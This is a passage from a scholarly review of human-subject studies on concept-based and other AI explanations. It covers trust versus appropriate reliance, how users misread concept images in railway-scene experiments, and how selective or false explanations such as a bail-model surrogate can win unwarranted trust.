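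Two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced nearly the same ranking as GPT-4o-mini on a smaller set of experiments, with factorisation first in both cases. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one language model. It is weak evidence about people, because language models have similar training and may share tendencies. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which conclusions from language models correlated with those from human studies, but they did not test any people. They acknowledge having no proof that people would rank the methods in the same way, and they present their results as a reason to invest in human studies, not as a replacement for them.

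People may well differ from language models in how they handle length. The average prompt had about 2,000 tokens, which a language model reads in full every time. Most of Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, so a method that does best with a language model by supplying more detail might do worse with them.

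## Trust and whether people rely on the model when they should

People who understand a model can still follow it when it is wrong. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to compare people's decisions with the right answers. Many studies also measure trust or agreement with the model, and these can rise while decisions get no better.

### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

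Trust is a belief, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had participants rate eight statements, including "I am wary of the system", on a seven-point scale. Other researchers ask for a trust rating after each decision, or infer trust from agreement, the share of cases in which the person's answer matches the model's. Unlike these measures, appropriate reliance depends on whether the model was right, since it means following correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

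Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Two people see its answers and then give their own.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 70) | 63 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 30) | 24 | 9 |
| Agreement with the model | 87% | 69% |
| Correct answers | 69 | 81 |

Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so the first user scores 63 + 6 = 69 and the second scores 60 + 21 = 81. The second user does much better despite agreeing with the model much less often. The first would have scored 70 by always following the model.

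Agreement alone says little about how well someone decides. A person with 69% agreement could have followed 69 right outputs and no wrong ones, for a score of 99, or 39 right ones and all 30 wrong ones, for a score of 39. With yes-or-no questions, though, agreement and accuracy together reveal which outputs the person followed:

right outputs followed = (agreement + correct answers − wrong outputs) / 2

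For the first user, this gives (87 + 69 − 30) / 2 = 63. The formula is useful when a study reports agreement and accuracy but not how often people followed wrong outputs.

A doctor who follows a model's wrong output might have made the same mistake on her own, so her error doesn't prove that the model misled her. To measure the model's influence, researchers also need to know how people answer without it. They can ask the same people before showing them the output, or ask a separate group that never sees it.

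### Clinicians with a skin-disease model

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people worked with concept bottleneck models. In the first, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each classified ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of the images. All the clinicians could change the concept values with sliders, and half also had saliency maps.

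Seven clinicians used the sliders, on what works out to 32 of the 120 images judged. Clinicians' diagnoses matched the model's initial diagnosis 81.8% of the time on the 88 images without interventions and 65.6% of the time on the 32 with them. Furby and colleagues interpret the 81.8% as over-trust because it is higher than the model's accuracy, and the 65.6% as a sign that interventions help people adjust their trust to the model's actual accuracy.

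They are right about the first number, at least if the model was about 70% accurate on those 88 images. Anyone who agrees with a model more often than it is right must be agreeing with some of its mistakes. The second conclusion is much weaker. The clinicians decided when to intervene, presumably most often when they already doubted the diagnosis, so their doubts could explain both the intervention and the disagreement. The model may also have been wrong more often on the images where they intervened than on the full set. Even if it was right on exactly 70% of them, someone could reach 65.6% agreement by following every wrong diagnosis and only about half of the right ones.

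Agreement with the model's final diagnosis was still 65.6% after interventions. Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose by almost 13 percentage points, to 78.1%, but they count a match with any diagnosis the model gave along the way. There were only two possible diagnoses, so once an intervention had reversed the model's answer, either choice counted as agreement.

Interventions made almost no difference to accuracy. Clinicians who used them were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Clinicians with saliency maps were right more often than those without (81.7% compared with 75.0%), but with six people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

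Across all 120 images, the clinicians agreed with the initial diagnosis 77.5% of the time and were correct 78.3% of the time. By the formula above, they followed roughly 63 of every 70 right diagnoses and 15 of every 30 wrong ones. Following half of the wrong diagnoses is a lot, but the clinicians would probably have made some of those mistakes anyway. They recognised 88.3% of the melanomas and only 68.3% of the harmless growths, which is safer than the reverse. They also reported giving the model's predictions little weight. No group worked without the model, so the study can't show whether it helped them.

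### Blackjack with two models

The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who each played 15 games of blackjack. They played the first game without help, and in the rest a model recommended each move. The model's concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Furby and colleagues scored the moves against a strategy guide, so luck didn't affect the results.

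Half the participants had a model whose recommendations were right 98.9% of the time in testing, and the other half had one that was right 81.3% of the time. In their discussion of agreement, Furby and colleagues mistakenly give these accuracies as 99.8% and 96.4%, which are the figures for the models' concepts. Participants agreed with 74.6% of the weaker model's recommendations, which is about 7 points below its true accuracy but about 22 points below the mistaken figure.

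Each model had four groups of 13 people. The table gives the average accuracy of their moves. For the groups that had sliders, it separates people who used them from people who didn't.

| What participants had | Better model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts as well | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts and sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
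| Saliency maps too, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Saliency maps too, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Participants who saw the concepts made better moves than those who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042). Participants who used the sliders did not differ significantly from those who had sliders but left them alone (p = 0.195) or those who had none (p = 0.27). The paper also gives overall averages of 83.3% for participants who intervened and 84.7% for those who didn't. These look swapped, because every group that intervened scored above 83.3%.

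The result for concepts is less secure than it sounds because Furby and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double the p-value to 0.084, above the usual limit of 0.05, and would raise the p-value for the clinicians' agreement from 0.03 to 0.06. The paper also reports about ten tests and mentions no correction for running so many, although one in twenty would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

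Users agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves with interventions and 77.1% of the rest. However, the 86.7% counts a match with any recommendation shown during the move. Agreement with the first recommendation was 76.7%, almost the same as on moves without interventions. Furby and colleagues see a risk of over-trust in the higher agreement, because accuracy did not rise with it among users of the better model. But that model is right 98.9% of the time, so following it is unlikely to make anyone play worse.

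Agreement with the model is a poor measure of trust after an intervention. A player who wants to stand (take no more cards) can move the sliders until the model recommends standing. Her move then matches the model's final recommendation only because she changed that recommendation.

People's interventions also helped the models less than the automated tests on X-rays and birds had suggested. In most cases they made the concept values more accurate, but only the weaker blackjack model gave clearly better recommendations. Furby and colleagues classified 160 of the 243 changes in the blackjack study as exploratory rather than corrective, for instance because the player moved a slider to a middle value or changed the same concept more than once. To see what the model would recommend with a different hand, a player has to enter a false value.

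At the end of the study, participants rated the explanations in a questionnaire. Those who had seen only the better model's recommendations, with no explanation, gave an average score of 0.74 out of 1, about the same as several groups with concepts and sliders. The ratings therefore seem to reflect a general impression of the system.

### A larger study of emails and birds

Bogani and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They analyzed data from 705 people in two studies and included a group that worked without a model. Other groups saw the model's answer alone, with six concepts, or with six concepts they could switch on and off. Each person judged ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight and wrong on two.

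In the first study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts, such as "time pressure" and "problem alert", are open to interpretation. People without the model were right 76% of the time, those who saw only its answer 81%, and both groups with concepts 83%. The three groups with a model did not differ significantly overall. But when the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer (p = 0.047). This is one of the few direct signs that concepts can reduce overreliance.

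In the second study, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Bogani and colleagues checked by hand that every concept was visible in the pictures. The table shows how often participants were right. The first three figures in the last column come from rounded averages and could be off by about five points.

| Support | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
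|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

When the model was right, every group with a model did significantly better than the group without one. When it was wrong, they appear to have done worse, though none of those differences was significant. Fixed concepts had helped people resist wrong answers about emails, but there is no sign that they did so with the birds. The overall improvement came from following right answers more often, and the model was right on eight items out of ten. With a less accurate model, the same behaviour could have lowered the overall score.

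Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, and the group that saw only the answer did not. However, neither concept group differed significantly from the answer-only group, so the direct comparison doesn't show that concepts added anything to the answer.

Bogani and colleagues do find such an advantage after excluding the 35% of the last group who never changed a concept. The remaining participants were right on 86% of the birds, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). They were also right on 65% of the birds the model got wrong. But these participants may just have been more diligent. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of participant in the email study brought no improvement. That supports their case a little, but diligence may help more when the task is to look closely at an unfamiliar bird. A fairer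 test would require everyone in one randomly assigned group to check the concepts before answering.

Participants left most of the model's concept errors uncorrected, even though the interface made corrections easy. For the birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For the emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Their corrections were clearly not random, but a designer can't count on users to catch the model's mistakes.

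The bird study also lost many participants. Of the 551 people recruited, 196 failed at least one attention check, and 130 of these were in the group without a model. Those who remained in that group were probably unusually attentive, so the comparison may understate how much the model helped.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups with a model in either study. People who had changed at least one concept gave the system a lower rating than the group that saw only the answer on one question, whether it could do the task better than a novice. Their median was 3.5 instead of 4 for the emails and 4 instead of 5 for the birds. They may have noticed the model's mistakes, or they may have been more sceptical from the start. In the bird study, these people also made better decisions, so a developer who measured success by trust would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

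### Doctors' trust in a melanoma classifier

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that explanations raised doctors' trust without clearly improving their accuracy. The AI system looks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two features typical of melanoma. The explanation names the features and outlines where the system found them.

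In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first unaided, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, was 66.2%, 72.3% and 73.2%, respectively. The diagnosis alone clearly improved accuracy, but the further gain of 0.9 points with the explanation was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

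Chanda and colleagues report that trust in the system's decisions rose by 17.52% when the explanations were added, and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25%. The average trust score across the images rose much less, from about 6.7 without explanations to about 7.0 with them, an increase of 3% to 4%. The 17.52% figure is probably an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which can be misleading. If one score rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (−50%), the average change is +25%, although the mean score is still 3.

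The trust scores also depended heavily on whether the clinician agreed with the system's diagnosis. They averaged 7.55 when the two diagnoses matched and 4.8 when they didn't, so a high score partly reflected agreement. In the last phase, the system also displayed how certain it was, but its level of certainty made no difference to trust, which averaged 6.95 for confident diagnoses and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

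The clinicians agreed with the system on 77.1% of the images without explanations and 79.5% with them. When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. This increase was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. If the classifier was right on about 81% of the study's images, as it was on its test set, the formula from the start of this section gives a rise in agreement of about 2 points when it was right. These results show no sign that explanations made the clinicians more selective about when to agree.

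Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the changes. The effect of the explanations varied with experience. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) gained more from explanations than from the diagnosis alone. Those who rarely practised dermoscopy did best with the diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when the explanations were added. The overall correlation between experience and benefit was weak (0.2), but the pattern makes sense because a list of features is most useful to someone who can check it against the image.

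A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists viewing 16 images. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with an explainable system than with one that gave no explanations, a small but statistically significant gain. This average does not show whether the dermatologists became better at rejecting the system's wrong diagnoses or just followed more of its right ones. Their eyes also fixed on more points when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that disagreeing takes more effort. A busy doctor may be less willing to make that effort than a participant in a study.

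Evidence from patient care so far concerns how accurate models are, not whether people rely on them when they should. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared a classifier with dermatologists at several German centres, and the classifier had higher balanced accuracy. The study did not examine explanations or whether the classifier changed how the dermatologists treated their patients.

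### More explanation for wrong predictions

Studies that rarely show people a wrong output reveal little about overreliance. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time. Six radiologists rated how likely 36 lung nodules were to be malignant. For 12 nodules, they saw only the model's prediction. For another 12, they also saw its scores for attributes such as roundness and margin sharpness. For the last 12, they saw the scores together with prototypes, which are typical example images for each attribute.

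When the model was right, the radiologists were more accurate the more it explained. When it was wrong, scores alone made little difference, but accuracy was lower with scores and prototypes together. With more explanation, the radiologists' confidence in right predictions stayed about the same, while their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise, when it should have fallen if they were relying on the model appropriately.

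The pattern is worrying but uncertain. Each kind of output came with only six wrong predictions, which gave 36 answers from the six radiologists. The nodules also differed between kinds of output, and those shown with prototypes may have been harder to judge. The radiologists saw a single two-dimensional slice instead of the full scan they were used to, which may have made them more willing to accept the model's opinion.

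The doctors nevertheless liked the explanations. Five of the six said that the attribute scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Several regarded the explanations as a second opinion or a reminder of the criteria. An explanation can be useful in that way even if it doesn't help a doctor spot the model's errors.

### Trust without a decision

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured only self-reported ratings. They showed 128 participants seven charts or heatmaps that explained predictions such as a patient's risk of dying or a fault on a circuit board. Each participant saw all seven twice, once without text and once with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, and participants' average rating of their own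 understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96.

The texts described input-feature explanations, so the result is only indirect evidence about concept-based explanations. It is still relevant to descriptions of activations, which also put a model's workings into fluent sentences. Trust rose on average in all seven scenarios, and there was a similar increase in an earlier sample of 63 people who read texts by an older language model.

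But the study can't show whether the 0.25-point increase in trust was justified, because participants made no decisions and the study did not compare their trust in right and wrong predictions. They may have had good reason to trust the predictions more, or they may have become more likely to accept wrong ones. The study also measured trust with a single rating and did not test whether participants understood the charts.

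Some of the increase may have come from claims about accuracy rather than from the explanation itself. The researchers had told the language model to mention any accuracy improvements the original studies reported. The text for the circuit board ended by saying that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but a reader can accept it without understanding the heatmap.

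Nearly all of the increase in trust was statistically associated with the increase in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have improved people's understanding or may only have made them feel that they understood. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that was not significant, although they had six additional paragraphs to read. They either skimmed the text or spent less time on the chart.

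Truss and colleagues recommend that developers also test comprehension, error detection and actual reliance, especially where mistakes are costly. For the circuit boards, they could include some sound boards that the model rejected and faulty ones that it passed, then ask participants which to throw away.

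## How people misread concept explanations

Users misread an explanation when they draw a wrong conclusion from it, even if the explanation is accurate. For example, a user may assume that the reasons for one decision apply to the whole class. Making the explanation more faithful does not prevent this error.

### Reading a set of concept images

Suppose a network labels a railway scene "dangerous", and the explanation consists of five other pictures that activate the network in a similar way. In all five, as in the original, somebody stands within a metre of the tracks, but the weather differs. The user should conclude that the network probably used the distance to the tracks and ignored the weather. In general, a feature that every picture shares with the original probably mattered, and a feature that varies probably did not.

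The strength of this inference depends on how common the feature is. If half the pictures in the collection show sunshine, five pictures chosen without regard to the weather will all be sunny with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If 90% show sunshine, the probability is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so five sunny pictures are very weak evidence. A feature can also repeat because it occurs together with the one the pictures were chosen for. If everyone photographed near the tracks was at the same station, pictures chosen for distance from the tracks will share the station too. Each set of pictures covers only one concept, so a feature that varies within a set may still affect the decision through another concept.

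The user then has to judge whether the network should have used the feature. A network that relies on the background may fail at the next station, so five identical backgrounds are a bad sign even though they make the pictures look like a very good match.

### Generalisations and consistent mistakes

Müller tested whether people make these judgements. Each of 33 participants saw 60 railway scenes with a simulated AI's verdict, "dangerous" or "not dangerous". They first said whether the verdict was correct. Then they saw five snippets from other pictures, presented as what the AI had seen, and rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. They also gave the concept a short label and explained their rating.

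Müller chose the snippets by hand to create five kinds of concept. For a picture of somebody walking on the tracks, a precise concept showed five people walking on the tracks. A generalisation showed people doing various things on the tracks, and a wrong-action concept showed five people standing on them. In a wrong-relation concept, everyone was walking, but some were beside the tracks or moving away from them. An irrelevant concept shared only a detail such as blue jeans with the original picture.

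| Concept | Relation to the tracks | Action | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | as in the original | as in the original | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | as in the original | varies | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | as in the original | the same wrong one each time | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | varies | as in the original | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | none | varies | 31.9 |

All the differences between these means were statistically significant except the one between generalisations and wrong actions. Participants noticed when the snippets got the relation to the tracks wrong, which is encouraging because a relation is harder to identify in a picture than an object is.

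Participants rated generalisations and wrong actions about equally, and both 6 to 8 points below the precise concept, as one would expect if they simply took off points for any mismatch with the original. The varied actions in the generalisation suggest that the AI recognises people on the tracks whatever they are doing, while the wrong action, five people standing, suggests that it mistakes walking for standing. Participants who drew these conclusions should have preferred the generalisation, and those who thought that actions were irrelevant to danger should have rated both as highly as the precise concept. With 33 participants, a small preference for generalisations could have gone undetected, but the observed difference went slightly the other way.

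The written explanations support this. Participants complained that concepts were too imprecise, but never that they were too precise. Some lowered their ratings because the original showed a man and the snippets included women or children. Müller suggests that they may have thought of the AI as a system for finding similar pictures, in which case more similarity is always better. They may also have overlooked the actions, since fewer than 40% of their labels for generalisations and wrong actions mentioned one. Or they may value generalisation, but only up to a point. Even the precise concepts showed different people in different clothes, which may have been as much variety as participants wanted.

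The labels also test more directly whether people can find what a set of pictures has in common. When the snippets shared only a surface feature, such as red clothing, just 42% of the labels mentioned any surface feature. Some participants wrote only "person" or "man". The analysis excluded two others because they had labelled the original picture instead of the concept.

Agreement with the AI's verdict affected scores more than most differences between concepts did. When the AI called a scene dangerous, precise concepts scored an average of 90.8 if participants agreed and 40.7 if they disagreed. Irrelevant concepts, such as people's clothes, scored 44.3 when participants agreed with the verdict, slightly more than precise concepts did when they disagreed. Participants didn't necessarily misread the explanations, because the instructions let them decide how much weight to give the verdict.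 But someone who checks a model mainly on decisions that seem right could easily be too lenient about the reasons behind them.

Preferring an AI that is precise about actions is also partly defensible, because whether a person on the tracks is running or sitting may affect the danger. A cleaner test would use a feature that has no bearing on danger.

### A repeated background

Müller and Klausing used the scene background for this purpose. All their photographs came from a railway testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only superficially. The 59 participants each rated 128 decisions by a simulated AI, each explained by five concept images. In each explanation, each of four features matched the original in either all five images or only two or three. The researchers tested every combination so they could measure each feature's effect separately.

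| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants were right to prefer repetition for the first three features, and they preferred it most strongly for distance, the most relevant one. They should have preferred variation for the background, but the table shows a small difference toward repetition, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

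Most participants rated repeated and varied backgrounds almost the same, so the average preference near zero was not the result of two opposing groups cancelling each other out. Only 8.5% clearly preferred the varied background, although the instruction video included a warning about too much similarity.

When the distance to the tracks varied, however, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same (p = 0.01). This preference is most misguided here, because such images suggest that the AI ignores how close people are to the tracks and uses the location instead. When distance, direction and action all matched the original, the background made no difference to ratings. So participants were indifferent to whether a model used the background in addition to the relevant features, and sometimes preferred one that seemed to use it instead of the most important feature. The finer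 breakdowns of this pattern have p-values just below 0.05 and may not replicate.

Müller and Klausing's main explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one they are asked, which psychologists call substitution. Participants may have checked only whether the images got the important things right, instead of working out what the AI represents. In an earlier experiment by Müller, participants knew that an AI could only detect people and could not judge danger, yet they rated it lower when the people it missed were in danger.

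Substitution explains why most participants were indifferent to the background, but not why some ratings rose when it was repeated. Perhaps participants wanted the AI to get at least something right. Or they may have read the images as they would an explanation from another person. A person pointing out a difference in direction will keep everything else the same, and ratings did depend more on direction when the background was constant. Müller and Klausing call this idea highly speculative.

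These results are less favourable than those for the husky classifier, where a saliency map could highlight just the snow. When concept images show whole scenes, users can find the fault only by comparing several images and noticing what they all share.

### What the ratings leave open

Neither experiment used a real AI. This gave the researchers full control, but real concept images would be less tidy. The experimental task was probably easier in one respect, because an identical background is hard to miss. A real network might instead rely on sunny weather or rural surroundings, and the scene would be different in every image.

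The participants came from a university pool and had no specialist knowledge of railways or AI. Train drivers pay attention to what people are doing and whether they seem aware of a train, so they might care more about a wrong action. They also use the surroundings to judge danger, so they might see a repeated background as a sign of competence. Engineers who know how often networks pick up irrelevant cues would presumably be more suspicious, but neither experiment included any.

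The most important limitation is that participants rated the AI's performance but never said which features they thought it had used. Someone could correctly infer that it used the background and still give it 80 points because the verdict was right. The experiments therefore show that people don't penalise signs of a fault, but not whether they recognise them. To separate the two, researchers could ask participants whether the AI had used the background, then have them predict its verdict for the same person at another location. They could also ask whether the AI should go into service, since a few points' difference on a slider may not change anyone's decision.

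### Filling in what the explanation leaves out

Users can also misread an explanation by drawing conclusions about something it doesn't cover. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, studied this with 200 people in the United Kingdom. It tested four types of explanation, none of which used concepts: feature importance (how much a model relies on each input overall), a decision surface (a chart of how the prediction changes with two inputs), a counterfactual (the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the prediction) and the model's own structure, shown as an equation or a decision tree. The models were simple enough for the researchers to be certain that every explanation was accurate.

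For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For instance, a chart of feature importance can show that a model relies mostly on blood glucose, but not whether a higher body-mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

Participants judged the settled statements correctly 85% of the time for the decision surface, 68% for feature importance, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model's structure. They did worse on the unsettled statements for every type of explanation, with a best result of 39% for the counterfactual. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight questions, although it was the right answer to four.

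Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but the results only partly support this. People understood counterfactuals less well than the two kinds of chart and overinterpreted them less often, as the conclusion would predict. However, they found the model's structure hardest to understand, yet were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the charts. People who understood the explanations better also didn't overinterpret them more than others did. The safer conclusion is that understanding an explanation doesn't prevent people from reading too much into it.

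When statements about feature importance or the model's structure couldn't be settled, people who judged them true or false were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. Asking people how clear an explanation is would therefore miss this mistake. Furby and colleagues report something similar for concept explanations. Participants in their studies generally rated the model's outputs as well understood, despite signs that people and the model made decisions differently.

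Concept explanations omit just as much. A TCAV score of 0.8 for "striped" is a share of pictures, but readers might easily take it to mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision, or that they mattered in the picture in front of them. A list of five concepts doesn't show what the model would do without them, or whether a sixth mattered nearly as much. People are probably no more careful with such explanations than with a bar chart, but Xuan and colleagues' percentages can't be applied to concept explanations.

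### Names that cover more than the concept

Like "sentiment neuron", any name for a concept brings its ordinary meaning with it, and the model's concept may be narrower.

*ConceptViz* (2025) describes a user of a tool for exploring the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model. The user had found a feature for superheroes and tried out different texts on another feature close to it. This second feature responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. Anyone who had labelled it "heroes" because of its neighbour would have wrongly expected it to respond to Greek myths. The user could test the label with the tool, but someone who reads "heroes" in a finished explanation has no reason to check whether it covers Hercules.

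The labels in Müller's study suggest that people often choose names that are too broad. In the precise concepts, all five snippets showed the same action, such as walking on the tracks, but only 56% of the labels mentioned an action. A typical label without one was "person on tracks", which implies that the AI would treat someone sitting on the rails the same way. The snippets gave no reason to believe that. Participants had been told to keep their labels short, so some may have noticed the action and left it out, but anyone who later saw only the label would still be misled.

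Some people almost never included the action, while others often did. If a developer asks one person to name the concepts in an explanation, the names will partly reflect that person's habits.

Müller suggests adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" to the snippets, so that people recognise varied actions as a generalisation. This might well help, since users would know which similarity to look for, but nobody has tested it in this setting. The phrase would also need to be accurate. If the network responded only to people standing on the tracks, "being on tracks" would be false and could mislead a careful user who might have read the pictures correctly without it.

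### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is a warning. Müller and Klausing's video gave a general one, using the example of recognising a dog, and few participants applied it to railway backgrounds. Because everyone watched the video, it is impossible to tell from the experiment whether the warning had a small effect or none. Warning specifically about backgrounds would probably work better, but it would only help with faults somebody had anticipated.

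Showing several explanations together is another option, but it did not work reliably when Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people for *Explanation Navigator*. The interviewees examined predictions about applications for a higher credit limit. One saw that three inputs had lowered an applicant's score and concluded that their values must be too low. This doesn't follow, because a large debt also lowers a score, and increasing it would lower the score further. When the interviewees later saw three types of explanation side by side, they tended to stick with the one they found most intuitive and either ignored the others or used them to confirm what they already believed.

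The researchers then built a chatbot that corrects such conclusions. It identifies the user's question, then uses the researchers' notes on each type of explanation to check whether the one on the screen can answer it. If not, the chatbot gives the reason and shows one that does. This follows research on how people give up misconceptions, which found that it helps to explain why the old belief is wrong and supply a correct one.

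They tested it with 316 people and two types of explanation, neither based on concepts. One was feature importance for a single applicant. The other was an ICE (individual conditional expectation) chart, which shows how the prediction for one applicant would change if only one input changed. Some participants saw only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. Others could also question a chatbot, which either stated only the explanation's limits or also gave a second explanation. All participants then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that participants recognised as unanswerable.

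| Support beforehand | Feature importance | ICE chart |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states the limits and adds a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

These effects are large, and they don't come from a general reluctance to answer. With feature importance, participants who had used either chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, at about 80% compared with 67.6%. However, participants who were told only the limits rated feature importance as less detailed than participants who were told no limits did. A developer who relies on satisfaction ratings might therefore remove the statement of limits. Adding the second explanation reversed the drop in ratings.

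The conditions were favourable, however. Participants who used the chatbot had to ask it at least ten questions, and they spent about six minutes longer on the study than those who didn't use it. The researchers had written the chatbot's notes with the mistakes from the interviews in mind, and the test covered the same kinds of mistake. Participants took the test immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether they would remember the limits a week later. Even with the most help, participants missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Every group that received a second explanation also received a statement of limits, so the study can't show how much the second explanation would have helped on its own.

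Explanations could highlight the parts of each concept image that made it count as an example. If the background were highlighted in all five railway scenes, users would no longer have to compare the scenes to notice it. *FaCT* (2025) compares concept images with and without such highlighting in a survey with 38 complete responses. But the survey's introduction taught participants to distinguish interpretable concepts from uninterpretable ones, so the survey measures how clear a concept seems. A user might find a highlighted background clear and still think the AI was right to use it.

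A contrast example would address that second mistake. Next to the five matching images, the explanation could show the same person at the same distance from the tracks against a different background, with the AI's new verdict. If "dangerous" changed to "not dangerous", the user would see both that the background mattered and why that is a problem. For the feature that responded to Harry Potter, the contrast would be a text about Hercules. Neither the railway experiments nor the chatbot study tested contrast examples with concept images. Müller and Klausing's design would suit such a test because half of its trials already repeat the background, and the ratings for those trials should fall if the contrast works.

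## Explanations that win trust they do not deserve

A user can understand an explanation and still trust the model too much. The explanation may describe the model incorrectly. It may be true but leave out the one thing that would have worried the user. Or it may make a wrong answer sound right, whether or not it describes the model accurately.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) uses a bank to illustrate the difference between false and selective explanations. If the bank refuses a loan and cites "employment stability", which its model never uses, the explanation is false. The bank might instead tell a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for less money. That can be true, but it is selective if being a man would also have been enough. A true explanation can also support a wrong answer,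 as when a network labelled an ox as a dalmatian because of its spots.

An explanation can mislead users without anyone intending to deceive them. A poor method can produce a false explanation by accident, every explanation leaves something out, and a language model can produce a fluent argument for an answer that nobody knew was wrong. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) calls such harms pitfalls when they are unintended and dark patterns when they are intended, and points out that a designer can turn a pitfall into a dark pattern by creating it on purpose. Fairwashing, a term from *Fairwashing* (2019), is always intentional. A dishonest company picks, from many plausible explanations, one that makes an unfair model look fair. But leaving something out on purpose isn't always dishonest. Martens and colleagues mention a card company whose detailed explanations of flagged payments teach fraudsters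 what to avoid.

### One bail model, four presentations

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested false explanations on law students who knew something about bail. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home until the trial. The explanations were for a model that predicted which defendants would flee or commit another crime. The researchers first asked 47 students which features such a model should and shouldn't use. The students were clearest that it should leave out race and gender, and they considered earlier jail terms and missed court dates the most relevant features to include.

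They then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. Because it consisted of readable if-then rules, they could show it directly to some participants. Others saw one of three explanations, also written as rules, which matched the model's output for 97% to 99% of the defendants in a test set. Each of the 41 students who took part saw one version and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

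| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | included | absent | 9.1% |
| First explanation | included | included | 10% |
| Second explanation | absent | absent | 70% |
| Third explanation | absent | included | 88% |

With only about ten people per group, the difference between 70% and 88% is one or two answers. The difference between 10% and 70% is much harder to attribute to chance, and the participants' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. The explanation that mentioned race still fared poorly after the features they wanted were added. Participants responded this way even though the researchers had warned them all that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

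The second and third explanations could match the model so closely because other facts about a defendant partly reveal race and gender, just as a surrogate could use hooves in place of stripes. One could expose these explanations by changing only the race in a defendant's record and running the model again. The model's answer might change, but the explanation's could not, because it does not use race.

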